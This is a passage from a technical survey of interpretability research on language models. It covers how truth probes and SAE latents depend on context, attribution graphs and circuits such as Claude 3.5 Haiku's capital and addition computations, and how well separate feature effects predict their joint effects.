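Training on opposite-day prompts rules out a direction that only tracks instructions to reverse answers, but the direction could still track the speaker's role. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that a probe's reading in Qwen2.5-7B changes with the answer the model keeps during a dialogue, which is consistent with tracking the role. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) finds that the direction separating claims people of a past era believed from claims they rejected is almost at right angles to the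 truth direction. A model could therefore keep a stable representation of truth alongside one of what a character would endorse, and a single probe could confuse the two.

A stable feature can also appear to reverse because the probe was trained on too narrow a set of contexts. If the true answer was also the expected one throughout the training data, the probe can't distinguish truth from expectedness, which is the XOR problem described earlier. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) therefore recommends training probes on honest and deceptive contexts together, and comparing one frozen direction with probes refitted in each context. If a direction trained on many conversations still separates true from false in new ones, the model kept a stable truth feature that the first probe had mixed with something else. If refitted probes succeed but no shared direction does, the representation changes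 with the context. If even refitted probes fail, the information is either gone or no longer linearly readable.

Probes trained only on affirmative statements mix a general truth direction with another that gives the opposite reading for negated statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that at layer 7 the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%. By the middle layers the general direction explained more, so a probe trained on too early a layer can make truth look more dependent on context than it is.

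The choice of layer is unlikely to explain the conversation results, because the reversal appeared in nearly every layer where Lampinen and colleagues could read factuality. However, they trained their probes only on general questions, so they haven't ruled out a stable direction that a more varied training set would reveal. The original probe fails as a lie detector whether or not such a direction exists.

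### Latents with a meaning only inside one passage

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied SAE latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. Many of these dense latents come in pairs with opposite directions, so each pair covers both ends of a single line. When the team removed the subspace of these latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on the result, the new SAE learned almost no dense latents. This suggests that dense latents reflect something in the model.

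Some pairs of latents in the middle layers fire on long stretches of text and switch when the subject changes. One layer-12 pair seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues call these context-binding latents because they seem to attach to whatever ideas are current in the passage.

To test this, the researchers let the model continue a text normally, then steered it towards each end of the line. An AI judge saw passages on which each latent had fired and decided which set the continuation resembled more. For several pairs, steering reliably moved the continuation to the intended subject when the example passages came from the same text. For the 11 best pairs, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear with same-text examples, compared with 53% to 80% with examples from other texts.

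A label based on one passage is therefore almost useless for another. But the direction could still have a stable meaning that is hard to name, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. It might, for instance, separate a passage's main thread from its background. Someone who knew this could then predict which parts of an unseen text would activate each latent. If the assignment is arbitrary, like the labels in the binding-ID proposal, no such rule would work, and researchers would have to determine the direction's meaning separately for each passage.

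### What a per-token dictionary assumes

A standard SAE encodes each activation without access to the others, and its loss is a sum over tokens. Shuffling all the tokens in the training data would leave the loss of any given SAE unchanged. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, express this as a statistical assumption:

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t)$$

where z_t is the sparse code at token t. In this picture, knowing which latents fire on one token says nothing about the next. The number of active latents also has the same distribution at the start of a text as at the end.

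Lubana and colleagues found that a weighted sum of the previous 500 activations can account for up to 80% of the variance at the current token. By comparison, 500 random directions would account for about 22% of a random vector in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. The number of dimensions that the activations occupy also grows with position in the text. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise reports that after an individual latent fires, the signal along its direction remains in later activations. Adding information about past latents improves the reconstruction, unless that information is shuffled.

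An SAE can have latents for a story's setting or a speaker's tone because attention has already brought context into each activation. However, its training objective doesn't reward representing the setting or tone consistently from one token to the next.

### Separating the predictable from the new

Lubana and colleagues' alternative, temporal feature analysis, splits each activation into a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new:

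$$x_t \approx D\,(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t})$$

The matrix D contains the dictionary's directions. The predicted code z_p is a mixture of codes from earlier tokens, weighted by an attention layer. An ordinary SAE encoder then turns the remainder into the new code z_n. Only z_n has to be sparse, so a topic that has lasted for 200 tokens doesn't use up active latents.

On Gemma-2-2B, this method reconstructed activations about as well as the best standard SAE. To see what each code captured, Lubana and colleagues separated slow from fast changes in the activations. The predicted code's similarity to the slow changes was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, while standard SAEs scored between 0.35 and 0.37. Within 50 synthetic stories, predicted codes were much more alike for two tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events. Standard SAEs mostly grouped tokens by word, so they grouped "and"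 in one scene with "and" in another. The predicted code also separated user from assistant text in dialogues, which standard SAEs did poorly.

Some of this smoothness comes from the method, since an average over earlier tokens changes slowly whatever the model does. A more informative test used a random walk through nine words. The team used each method's codes to replace the last token's position in the graph with another word's. With the predicted code, the model's next word changed as the graph required for four of the nine targets. No other code worked for any target. This shows that the predicted code contains something the model uses, though the intervention often fails.

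The method worked less well near the end of the network. At layer 26 of a Llama model, the new code accounted for most of the reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers drop much of the context when preparing the next word. If so, standard SAEs may suit those layers better.

### Averaging over a turn

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) uses a simpler method, which averages the activations of all tokens in one turn of a conversation and trains an ordinary SAE on the averages. In a 100-token turn, a component of strength 1 at every token keeps its strength in the average, while a component of strength 5 at a single token shrinks to 0.05. The average therefore reflects tone, topic and similar properties more than individual words. It also leaves fewer activations to inspect. With 128 active latents per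 input, a 200-token turn produces 25,600 activations if the SAE runs on each token and 128 if it runs on the average.

Turn-averaged and per-token SAEs were trained on the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on a large collection of existing chatbot conversations. In one turn, the assistant wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had an active latent for wrong answers to puzzles of this type, while the most active per-token latents concerned digits and arithmetic. No single token in "95" is wrong on its own, so a search through individual tokens can easily miss this kind of property.

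Der and colleagues then gave an AI judge lists of latent descriptions. The judge picked the right turn out of ten 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95.0% with per-token latents, which often refer to distinctive words. It judged the turn-averaged list the more complete description of a turn in 79.7% of comparisons (77% in Anthropic's summary of the work). This advantage may come partly from the descriptions, which another model wrote from whole turns for the turn-averaged latents but from individual tokens for the per-token latents.

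Each kind of SAE poorly reconstructs the activations the other was trained on. On averaged activations, the per-token SAE had an error of 0.355, compared with 0.097 for the turn-averaged SAE. On individual tokens, the turn-averaged SAE had an error of 1.80, which is worse than always outputting zero (an error of 1). A nested SAE, in which half of the latents must also reconstruct the average, nearly matched each of them on its own kind of activation, with errors of 0.116 on averages and 0.167 on tokens (compared with 0.162 for the per-token SAE). But the judge usually preferred the other SAEs' descriptions to the nested SAE's.

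Averaging also discards order. A turn that begins with a refusal and ends with compliance may look like a weak mixture of the two, and they can cancel out if their directions are opposite. Temporal feature analysis and turn-averaged SAEs both describe lasting properties better than a per-token dictionary does, but each still gives a latent the same direction in every text. If the direction for "factual" reverses halfway through a conversation, a latent labeled "factual" will be misleading in either method, as the probe was.

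## How circuits build a concept from several features

A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them. It shows how the model computes some latents from others, which a list of active latents doesn't. One way to map a circuit is an attribution graph, which quantifies how much each active latent contributed to later latents and to the output for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method used to study two well-known cases, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of Texas and adds two numbers.

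### From latents to a graph

SAE latents make it hard to trace a computation through an MLP layer, because the layer's nonlinear neurons lie between the latents before it and those after it. A transcoder avoids this problem by computing its latents from the layer's input and approximating the layer's output as a weighted sum of their decoder directions. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent takes the residual stream at one layer as input and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs.

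Two other nonlinear steps remain: the softmax that sets attention, and normalisation, which rescales an activation before a layer reads it. The team holds the attention patterns and scaling factors at the values they have on the prompt. Everything between one latent's output and a later latent's input is then addition and multiplication by fixed matrices, so the influence of latent s on latent t is a single number:

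$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad a_t = \text{JumpReLU}\Big(\sum_s A_{s\to t}\Big)$$

Here a_s is how strongly s fires, and w is the sum over all the routes from s to t that don't pass through another latent. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds the latent's threshold and otherwise returns zero.

The nodes of the graph are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the likely output tokens and the errors. Each error node holds what the transcoder did not reproduce at one layer and position. Error nodes make the totals match the real model exactly, but they have no inputs and no interpretation. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents and still had a normalised error of 21.7%.

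Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune nodes and edges that have little influence on the output through any path. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes, and the remaining graph explains 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and they group similar ones by hand.

A graph describes the transcoder's version of the computation, so it is only a hypothesis about the model. To test it, researchers change some latents' contributions in the real model and check whether other latents and the output change as predicted. Across pairs of latents, the graph's estimate of the earlier latent's influence on the later one had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier latent. Predictions were much less accurate for layers far after the change. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated one of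 the published case studies with ordinary neurons and got analogous results, which suggests that such circuits aren't just a product of transcoder training.

### How "Texas" and "say a capital" lead to "Austin"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". In the attribution graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" activate a group they labelled "say a capital". Both groups then activate latents that promote the word "Austin". A more direct path that skips the Texas latents also contributes.

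The team inhibited one group at a time by setting its latents to a negative multiple of their normal values, which is a stronger change than removing them. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but barely affected "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals. The team also replaced the Texas latents with California latents, taken from the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento".

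The simplified graph has no node for "the capital of Texas". That combination exists only as two paths that meet at the "say Austin" node, whose latents represent a word to output.

It isn't clear that anything in the model requires both inputs. Suppose "Texas" adds 2 to the logits of Austin and Houston, and "say a capital" adds 2 to the logits of Austin and Sacramento. Austin then has a logit of 4 and the others have 2, so Austin gets 79% of the probability even though every contribution is additive. Without "Texas", Austin and Sacramento tie, and without "say a capital", Austin and Houston tie. Inhibition experiments on a real model would therefore give much the same results whether the contributions were additive or "say Austin" fired only when both inputs were present. Distinguishing the two would also require measuring "say Austin" with both groups inhibited and computing the four-term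 contrast.

Ameisen and colleagues found a similar pattern in an 18-layer model that completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, including football. The other starts from the name, promotes basketball and suppresses football. In this circuit, one combination does have its own node, a latent in layer 1 that responds to the token pair "Michael Jordan".

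### Swapping countries and relations

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler kind of circuit on more examples in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They ran SAEs on every layer of Gemma 2 2B while it answered questions about the capital, currency and language of ten countries. They linked two latents in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens correlated above 0.9, then dropped latents that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text. The remaining links joined the latents into separate groups, which the researchers call components. Some components matched a country and others a relation such as "capital of".

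They then switched off the components for the prompt's country or relation and amplified those for a different one. When the prompt asked for China's capital, switching to the Nigeria component gave "Abuja", switching to the language component gave "Chinese", and switching both gave "English". The table shows how often the model gave the answer that matched the new components.

| Task | New concept | New relation | Both new |
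|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Country facts, one latent per component | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changing verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

If the two kinds of swap failed independently, both would succeed about 89% of the time for country facts (0.96 × 0.93). The observed rate of 90% suggests that the Nigeria component works about equally well with any of the three relations.

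The most influential China components were also the same for capital and currency prompts, which suggests that the model represents the country and the relation separately and uses both to look up the answer. However, Deng and colleagues defined each country's component as the part shared by all three relations, which would discard any latent specific to "China's capital". They also chose the relevant components by hand, and a high correlation between two latents doesn't show that one activates the other.

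Switching only the relation to a synonym, an antonym or a past tense never worked, and switching the verb as well worked at most 2% of the time. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may handle such relations. Lindsey and colleagues' graph for the opposite of "small" is missing a similar step. The antonym latents seem to produce "large" partly by changing where heads attend, which a graph with fixed attention patterns can't show. The QK attributions described earlier can help explain those patterns.

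### Adding 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku uses several paths at once. In the path for the last digit, latents for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a latent for that pair (_6 + _9), which activates one for sums ending in 5. Another path estimates the size of the answer, using a latent for "about 36 plus about 60" and then one for "about 92". Together, the two paths activate latents for sums ending in 95, and the model outputs 95.

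Ameisen and colleagues call the latents for pairs "lookup-table latents". They plotted each latent's activity on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 to see exactly which pairs it responds to. The graph has nodes for the pair of last digits and for pairs of approximate sizes. Only the overlap of these coarser combinations represents the exact pair "36 and 59".

Lookup-table latents are necessary because a latent can't detect a sum in one step. Its input before the threshold is a part that depends on the first number, plus a part that depends on the second, plus a constant. If p(x, y) is this input for x + y, then

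$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

A latent for "the sum is 5" must fire for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, these pairs give the latent the same total input as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of the latter must also exceed the threshold, although their sums are 4 and 6. The same restriction applies to a neuron. A network can instead detect 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 separately and combine the results in a later layer. Lookup-table latents are therefore better evidence of a real intermediate step than blue-square latents in an SAE, which no computation requires. The transcoder may still divide the work into different pairs than the model does.

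Interventions mostly matched the graph. Inhibiting "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The final 8 could come from adding 9 + 9, but this explanation is doubtful because inhibiting "ends in 9" gave 91 instead of the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. Inhibiting the _6 + _9 latents spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers.

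The _6 + _9 latent also fires in text that isn't an arithmetic problem. In one citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year 1995. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 36 + 59 = 95. Replacing the _6 + _9 latents with _9 + _9 latents changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. The effect of a lookup-table latent can depend on what else is active. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", latents for 4 + 5 promote the output "9", but they also activate latents that use 9 as a step towards 27.

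### Assigning credit in an AND gate

An edge shows how much one latent added to another's input, which isn't the same as how much the second latent depends on the first. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(3a + 3b − 4), where a and b are each 0 or 1. With both present, the input to the ReLU is 3 + 3 − 4 = 2, so the output is 2. With only one, the input is −1 and the output is 0. Linear attribution on the prompt with both inputs assigns 3 to each, but removing either one reduces the output from 2 to 0. The effects of removing each input separately therefore add up to 4, twice the original output.

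Changing only the constant gives units with the same edges but different behaviour:

| Unit | Both present | One present | Each edge | Lost by removing one | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(3a + 3b − 4) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 |
| ReLU(3a + 3b − 2) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 of 4 | 2 |
| ReLU(3a + 3b) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 of 6 | 0 |

With JumpReLU, a threshold of 4 has the same effect as in the first row. Two inputs of 3 give an output of 6, and a single input of 3 gives 0. The edges add up exactly to the output, so the graph looks like a complete account of two independent contributions, although neither input has any effect without the other.

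The edges don't show whether a unit needs both of its inputs. A graph for a prompt with only one of the inputs doesn't help either, because the unit is inactive there and has no node. Ameisen and colleagues describe a related problem with latents for "can't answer", which latents for familiar names suppress. Explaining why the model attempts an answer requires knowing why the "can't answer" latents are inactive. The team found these inactive latents by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the invented "Michael Batkin".

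For the lookup-table latents, the plots of all 10,000 problems made up for the missing information, but most concepts have no complete list of inputs to try.

### Telling AND from OR

One solution is to run the intervention in both directions. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, compare noising, which starts from a normal run and corrupts one input, with denoising, which starts from a corrupted run and restores one input. In the AND gate above, corrupting *a* reduces the output from 2 to 0, so noising detects *a*. Restoring *a* while *b* is still corrupted leaves the output at 0, so denoising misses it. In an OR gate, where either input alone is enough, denoising detects the inputs and noising misses them. Both methods detect inputs whose effects add.

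Chen and colleagues used noising and denoising to sort connections in GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They labelled a connection AND if they found it only by noising, OR if they found it only by denoising, and ADDER if they found it by both. They then removed one or two connections into the same component and measured the change in the model's output. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR connection did little damage, and removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one.

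The single removals only weakly confirm the sorting, because noising had already sorted the connections by roughly the same test. The AND and ADDER results for two removals are informative. AND gates tended to join components with different functions, while OR gates mostly joined interchangeable copies of the same function. The sorting works only if both methods keep similar numbers of connections. Otherwise, it misclassifies some ADDER connections as AND or OR. The connections in this study run between whole attention heads and MLP layers, so the results don't show how often individual latents form AND gates.

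### Interactions between crosscoder latents

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) takes a different approach, based on compact proofs about a model. Running a model on every example in a dataset proves what loss it reaches. A compact proof is shorter because it uses an explanation of how the model works, and a better explanation should allow a shorter proof or a tighter guarantee. The paper uses a crosscoder as its explanation. A crosscoder is a dictionary like an SAE, but each of its latents helps reconstruct the activations of many layers.

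To keep the proof short, the calculation at each MLP neuron uses only the latent that contributes most to the neuron's input. The other latents' contributions become an error term, which the paper uses as its measure of interaction. If i is the dominant latent at neuron k and j is another latent, the measure is

$$I_k(i,j) = \frac{\lVert w_k\rVert}{N}\,|c_{jk}|$$

where c_jk is what j contributes to the neuron's input, w_k is the vector the neuron writes, and N is a constant for the layer.

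This measure is broader than the four-term contrast. It is the same in all three rows of the AND-gate table because the second input contributes 3 in each, although the last row has no interaction. It bounds the error from ignoring the other latents, whether they interact with the dominant one or only add to it.

In a small model trained on children's stories, the dominant latent supplied on average 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. Penalizing the other contributions during training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. With only the dominant latent kept at each neuron and token in the middle layer, a crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty preserved 63% of the performance of the full reconstruction, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

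The penalty also reduced interactions as measured by Shapley–Taylor indices, an established but much slower method, so it did more than remove additive contributions. Interactions may have fallen because the crosscoder learned more composed latents. A single "blue square" latent can dominate a neuron that would otherwise depend on both "blue" and "square", so a low score doesn't show that the model itself combines fewer features. The measure also covers only MLP layers, and the errors are still too large for a useful guarantee about a whole model.

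### Connections that hold across prompts

An attribution graph applies to one prompt. To find connections that hold across all prompts, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied the directions that one latent writes by the direction that a later latent reads. They call the result a virtual weight. It depends only on the two latents, but it leaves out influence through attention. When they restricted the analysis to latents active on addition problems, most virtual weights made sense. For example, latents for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both had positive weights to latents for numbers ending in 5.

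Across all latents, many of the largest virtual weights are meaningless. Suppose three latents share a two-dimensional space, pointing 120 degrees apart. Any two have an inner product of −0.5, so each seems to inhibit the other two. If no text activates two of them together, these connections never affect the output, and removing them would not lower the training loss. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a small network on two sets of 100 features, where features from different sets never occurred together. The weights between the two sets varied more than the weights within each set and included very large negative ones.

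Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found such a connection in a trained one-layer model. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (a unit of prediction error). But about half of a random sample of weights were at least slightly helpful on average. The model's 2.9 million parameters expand to about 331 million virtual weights, so tens of millions would remain even after removing all the interference.

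A cheaper filter uses how often latents fire together. Ameisen and colleagues multiply the virtual weight V from latent i to latent j by a measure of joint activity:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

The name is short for target-weighted expected residual attribution. If i and j never fire together, the result is zero, which removes the false connections in the example with three latents. A zero result also removes a real connection if one latent always prevents the other from firing, as latents for familiar names may do to the "can't answer" latent.

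### Predicting which latents steer the model

TWERA can help distinguish latents that look alike. In May 2026, Anthropic published a preliminary comparison of two latents that both fired on the word "green" and promoted green-related tokens. When the model was asked about the colour of grass, inhibiting one latent changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

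The latent that changed the answer had a connection to a latent for saying "green" among its strongest downstream connections. The other latent connected mainly to latents for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, so the researchers expected it to matter when the model was asked for the hex value of green. On that prompt, inhibiting it changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. The two latents belong to different circuits, although both stand for green if one looks only at when they fire.

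To test whether this generalises, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar latents. In each group, only one latent changed the answer to a given prompt, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means the right latent always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when given only the texts that most strongly activate each latent. Adding the tokens each latent promotes barely changed the score (0.446), while adding the downstream connections instead improved it to 0.381. With all three kinds of information, the score was 0.355, so the model still often ranked the wrong latent first.

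## How well separate feature effects predict their joint effect

Researchers usually test latents one at a time, but explanations and steering often involve several at once. Single tests are enough to predict what a combination will do only if the effects of the separate latents add up. Otherwise, researchers have to test combinations, and 16 latents have 65,536 of them. Ma and colleagues measured the error from assuming that the effects add up.

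### The additivity residual

For each prompt, they took the 16 latents that fired most strongly at one layer and one token position. They removed some of these by subtracting their contributions z_i d_i from the activation, ran the rest of the model, and recorded a single number, such as the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. They left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the weaker latents and the SAE's reconstruction error.

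Let g(S) be the output when only the latents in the set S remain out of the 16. An additive model predicts it as

$$a(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

where θ_i is the effect of latent i. The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) is the share of the variation in output that even the best additive model leaves unexplained:

$$\text{SAR}_1 = \min_a \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(g(S) - a(S))^2\big]}{\text{Var}[g(S)]}$$

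The average and variance weight all subsets equally. A residual of 0 means that adding the separate effects always gives the right output, and a residual of 1 means that adding them does no better than always predicting the average. Ma and colleagues estimated the residual from 384 random subsets per prompt, fitting the additive model to 256 and testing it on the other 128.

Suppose there are only two latents, and the output is 0 with neither, 1 with either alone, and 4 with both. Their joint effect is twice the sum of their separate effects. The best additive model sets θ₀ to −0.5 and both effects to 2, so it predicts −0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 3.5. Each prediction is off by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 0.25. The variance of the outputs is 2.25, so the residual is 0.25 / 2.25, or only about 0.11.

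The additive model does so well because it gives each latent an effect of 2, the average of its effect without the other latent (1) and with it (3). Finding that average requires testing combinations. The effects measured by adding each latent alone sum to 2, and those measured by removing each latent alone from the full set sum to 6, but the actual joint effect is 4. A small residual therefore doesn't mean that one can predict the joint effect by adding up effects measured one at a time.

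| Output with neither | Output with either one | Output with both | Interaction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 |

The third row is an AND gate, but its residual is only 0.33. If 14 other latents each add 1 to the output, the variance rises from 0.75 to 4.25 and the residual falls to 0.06. A residual of 0.06 can therefore occur even when two of the 16 latents form a perfect AND gate.

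Weighting the subsets equally also makes the residual weak evidence about the small changes to a normal activation that most experiments on single latents make. A typical subset contains about half of the latents, and only 137 of the 65,536 subsets (0.2%) are missing two or fewer latents.

### Small residuals in most settings

Ma and colleagues found positive residuals in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour that they tested. The same procedure gave zero, up to rounding error, for outputs that were linear by construction, so the residuals aren't a numerical artefact. At the main layer they chose for each of three models, the median residuals ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so an additive model explained 92% to 98% of the variation.

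The residual was smaller at the latest layer than at the earliest in eight of nine comparisons. For factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.28 at layer 8 to 0.09 at layer 27. This may have little to do with the latents, since less computation remains after a later layer and there are fewer nonlinear steps in which effects could interact.

The residual also depends on the number of latents. In Gemma 3 1B, the residual for comparing numbers rose from 0.046 with 6 latents to 0.087 with 20.

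### Are SAE latents better than arbitrary pieces?

A small residual could be a property of the model's later layers, with no credit due to the SAE. The mixed coordinates mentioned in the first section test this by cutting the same total contribution into different pieces. With three latents whose contributions are δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃, one way to do this is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2\delta_1 + 2\delta_2 - \delta_3), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-\delta_1 + 2\delta_2 + 2\delta_3), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2\delta_1 - \delta_2 + 2\delta_3)$$

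The mixed pieces add up to δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ and span the same space as the originals. This change of coordinates is a rotation. For each prompt, Ma and colleagues applied eight random rotations to all 16 latents and measured the residual for keeping or removing the mixed pieces.

The SAE latents had a lower median residual in all 18 comparisons of model and behaviour. Some gaps were large, such as for subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B (0.0218 against 0.1196). Others were tiny, such as when the same model compared numbers (0.0646 against 0.0656). On that task, the SAE latents did better than the typical rotation on only 54% of prompts.

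Larger changes to the activation can't explain the gaps, because random removals move the activation by the same mean squared distance in both cases. But removing a rotated piece puts the model in a more unusual state than removing an SAE latent, which sets that latent to zero. Removing the first piece above leaves latents 1 and 2 at a third of their normal strength and raises latent 3 to four thirds. This difference may explain some of the SAE latents' advantage. The result is good evidence that SAE latents are better units than random mixtures of them, though such mixtures are a weak baseline.

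A dictionary that reconstructs activations more accurately doesn't necessarily have latents whose separate effects better predict their joint effect. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at one layer of Gemma 3 1B, counting how often the additive model wrongly predicted whether removing a set of latents would raise or lower the output. Across prompts, these mistakes correlated with the additivity residual at 0.27 to 0.43, but with the reconstruction error at −0.11 to −0.01.

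### Adding pairs

The pairwise model gives every pair of latents its own term, adding 120 coefficients to the additive model's 17. Ma and colleagues evaluated both models by rank fidelity, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of subsets not used for fitting. Rank fidelity improved in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, with the average rising from 0.9782 to 0.9959. Replacing the pairs with 120 random triples gave worse results than the pairs in all 18, so the improvement isn't just due to having more coefficients.

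The additive model was already good at ranking, so the benefit is clearer in the other measures. On average, the share of subsets for which the model predicted the wrong direction of change fell from about 9% to 5%. When the researchers used each model to choose the subset with the highest output, the average gap between the chosen subset's output and the true highest output fell from 2.7% to 0.5% of the output range.

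Additive predictions were much worse for steering. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1-8B, each for a different layer, and added 1,024 combinations of them while the model answered 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. The quantity being predicted was the model's accuracy.

| Model of the joint effect | Unexplained variation | Rank fidelity |
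|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.64 | 0.5874 |
| With pairs | 0.39 | 0.7790 |

Anyone who picks steering directions by testing them separately could therefore choose a poor combination. The average combines very different results across subjects. Including pairs raised rank fidelity from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.42 in law, one of four subjects out of 14 where it fell. With only 100 questions per subject, a model with 137 coefficients can easily overfit.

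The steering residual isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Steering adds directions at many layers instead of removing contributions at one, so directions added at early layers change the computation that later ones act on. Also, accuracy changes only when one option overtakes another, so effects that add perfectly in the logits can still interact in accuracy, as they can in probability.

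### Combinations that the residual can't detect

Except in the steering test, the method only removes latents that are active at one position, so it can't show what "blue" and "square" would do together if a prompt activates "blue" but not "square". As with the crosscoder measure, a dictionary could also lower its residual by learning more composed latents, without the model becoming more additive.

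Attention matches are also hard to detect this way. In the banana example, the activation at "banana" would stay fixed, so removing latents at the other position would change the score additively and would not reveal their interaction with "banana".

The test keeps the SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct, fixed. If the model adds a component for blue squares and the SAE misses it, removing any subset of the "blue" and "square" latents leaves that component in place, and its effect becomes part of the constant θ₀. Keeping the error fixed is still sensible, because otherwise the test would measure how the model behaves on the SAE's reconstructions instead of its own activations.

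### When added words switch latents off

All these tests also take the list of active latents as given, but in ordinary text, adding a word can change which latents are active. If latents represented independent properties, the set active on a combined input would be the union of the sets active on its parts. Bolik and colleagues, whose adjective test the first section described, checked this on synthetic activations before turning to real text.

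They started with 10, 50 or 100 known directions in a 50-dimensional space and trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on random sums of them. They then compared the latents active when two features were present with the union of the latents active for each feature alone. Recall is the share of the union that stays active for the pair, and precision is the share of the pair's active latents that belong to the union. Jaccard similarity is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either. All three were mostly between 0.8 and 1.0. In a larger version with up to 5,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, very narrow SAEs failed, but wide enough ones again came close to the union, in some cases with fewer latents than features.

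Their test on real text covered only the noun's own latents. Adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of these. The first adjective usually switched off the most, and with only one adjective, the share switched off rose with depth to around 50% in the later layers.

The SAEs' latents were often close to their activation thresholds. In Gemma 3 270M, up to about 60% of the lost latents in the middle layers had been active in an earlier layer, according to the same SAE. At the noun, the encoder's input to about 80% of these was near zero rather than strongly negative, so the signal had faded without being suppressed. In Mistral-7B, however, nearly all such inputs were negative. Counting latents as either on or off can make a gradual change look sudden.

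Bolik and colleagues considered two explanations. The first is interference, in which the adjective's directions overlap slightly with the noun's latents and push them below their thresholds. They simulated this by adding random decoder directions to real activations. In the Gemma models, this switched off a similar share of latents in some early and middle layers but didn't reproduce the rise with depth.

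The second is absorption, in which a latent for, say, "yellow shovel" fires in place of the one for "shovel". They doubt that this is the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, showed the same trends as the other kinds. This is weak evidence, because the comparison varies both the kind of SAE and the model. The Matryoshka SAEs were all for Gemma models, and the others were for different models. The synthetic features also occurred independently of each other, so absorption had little chance to appear in that experiment.

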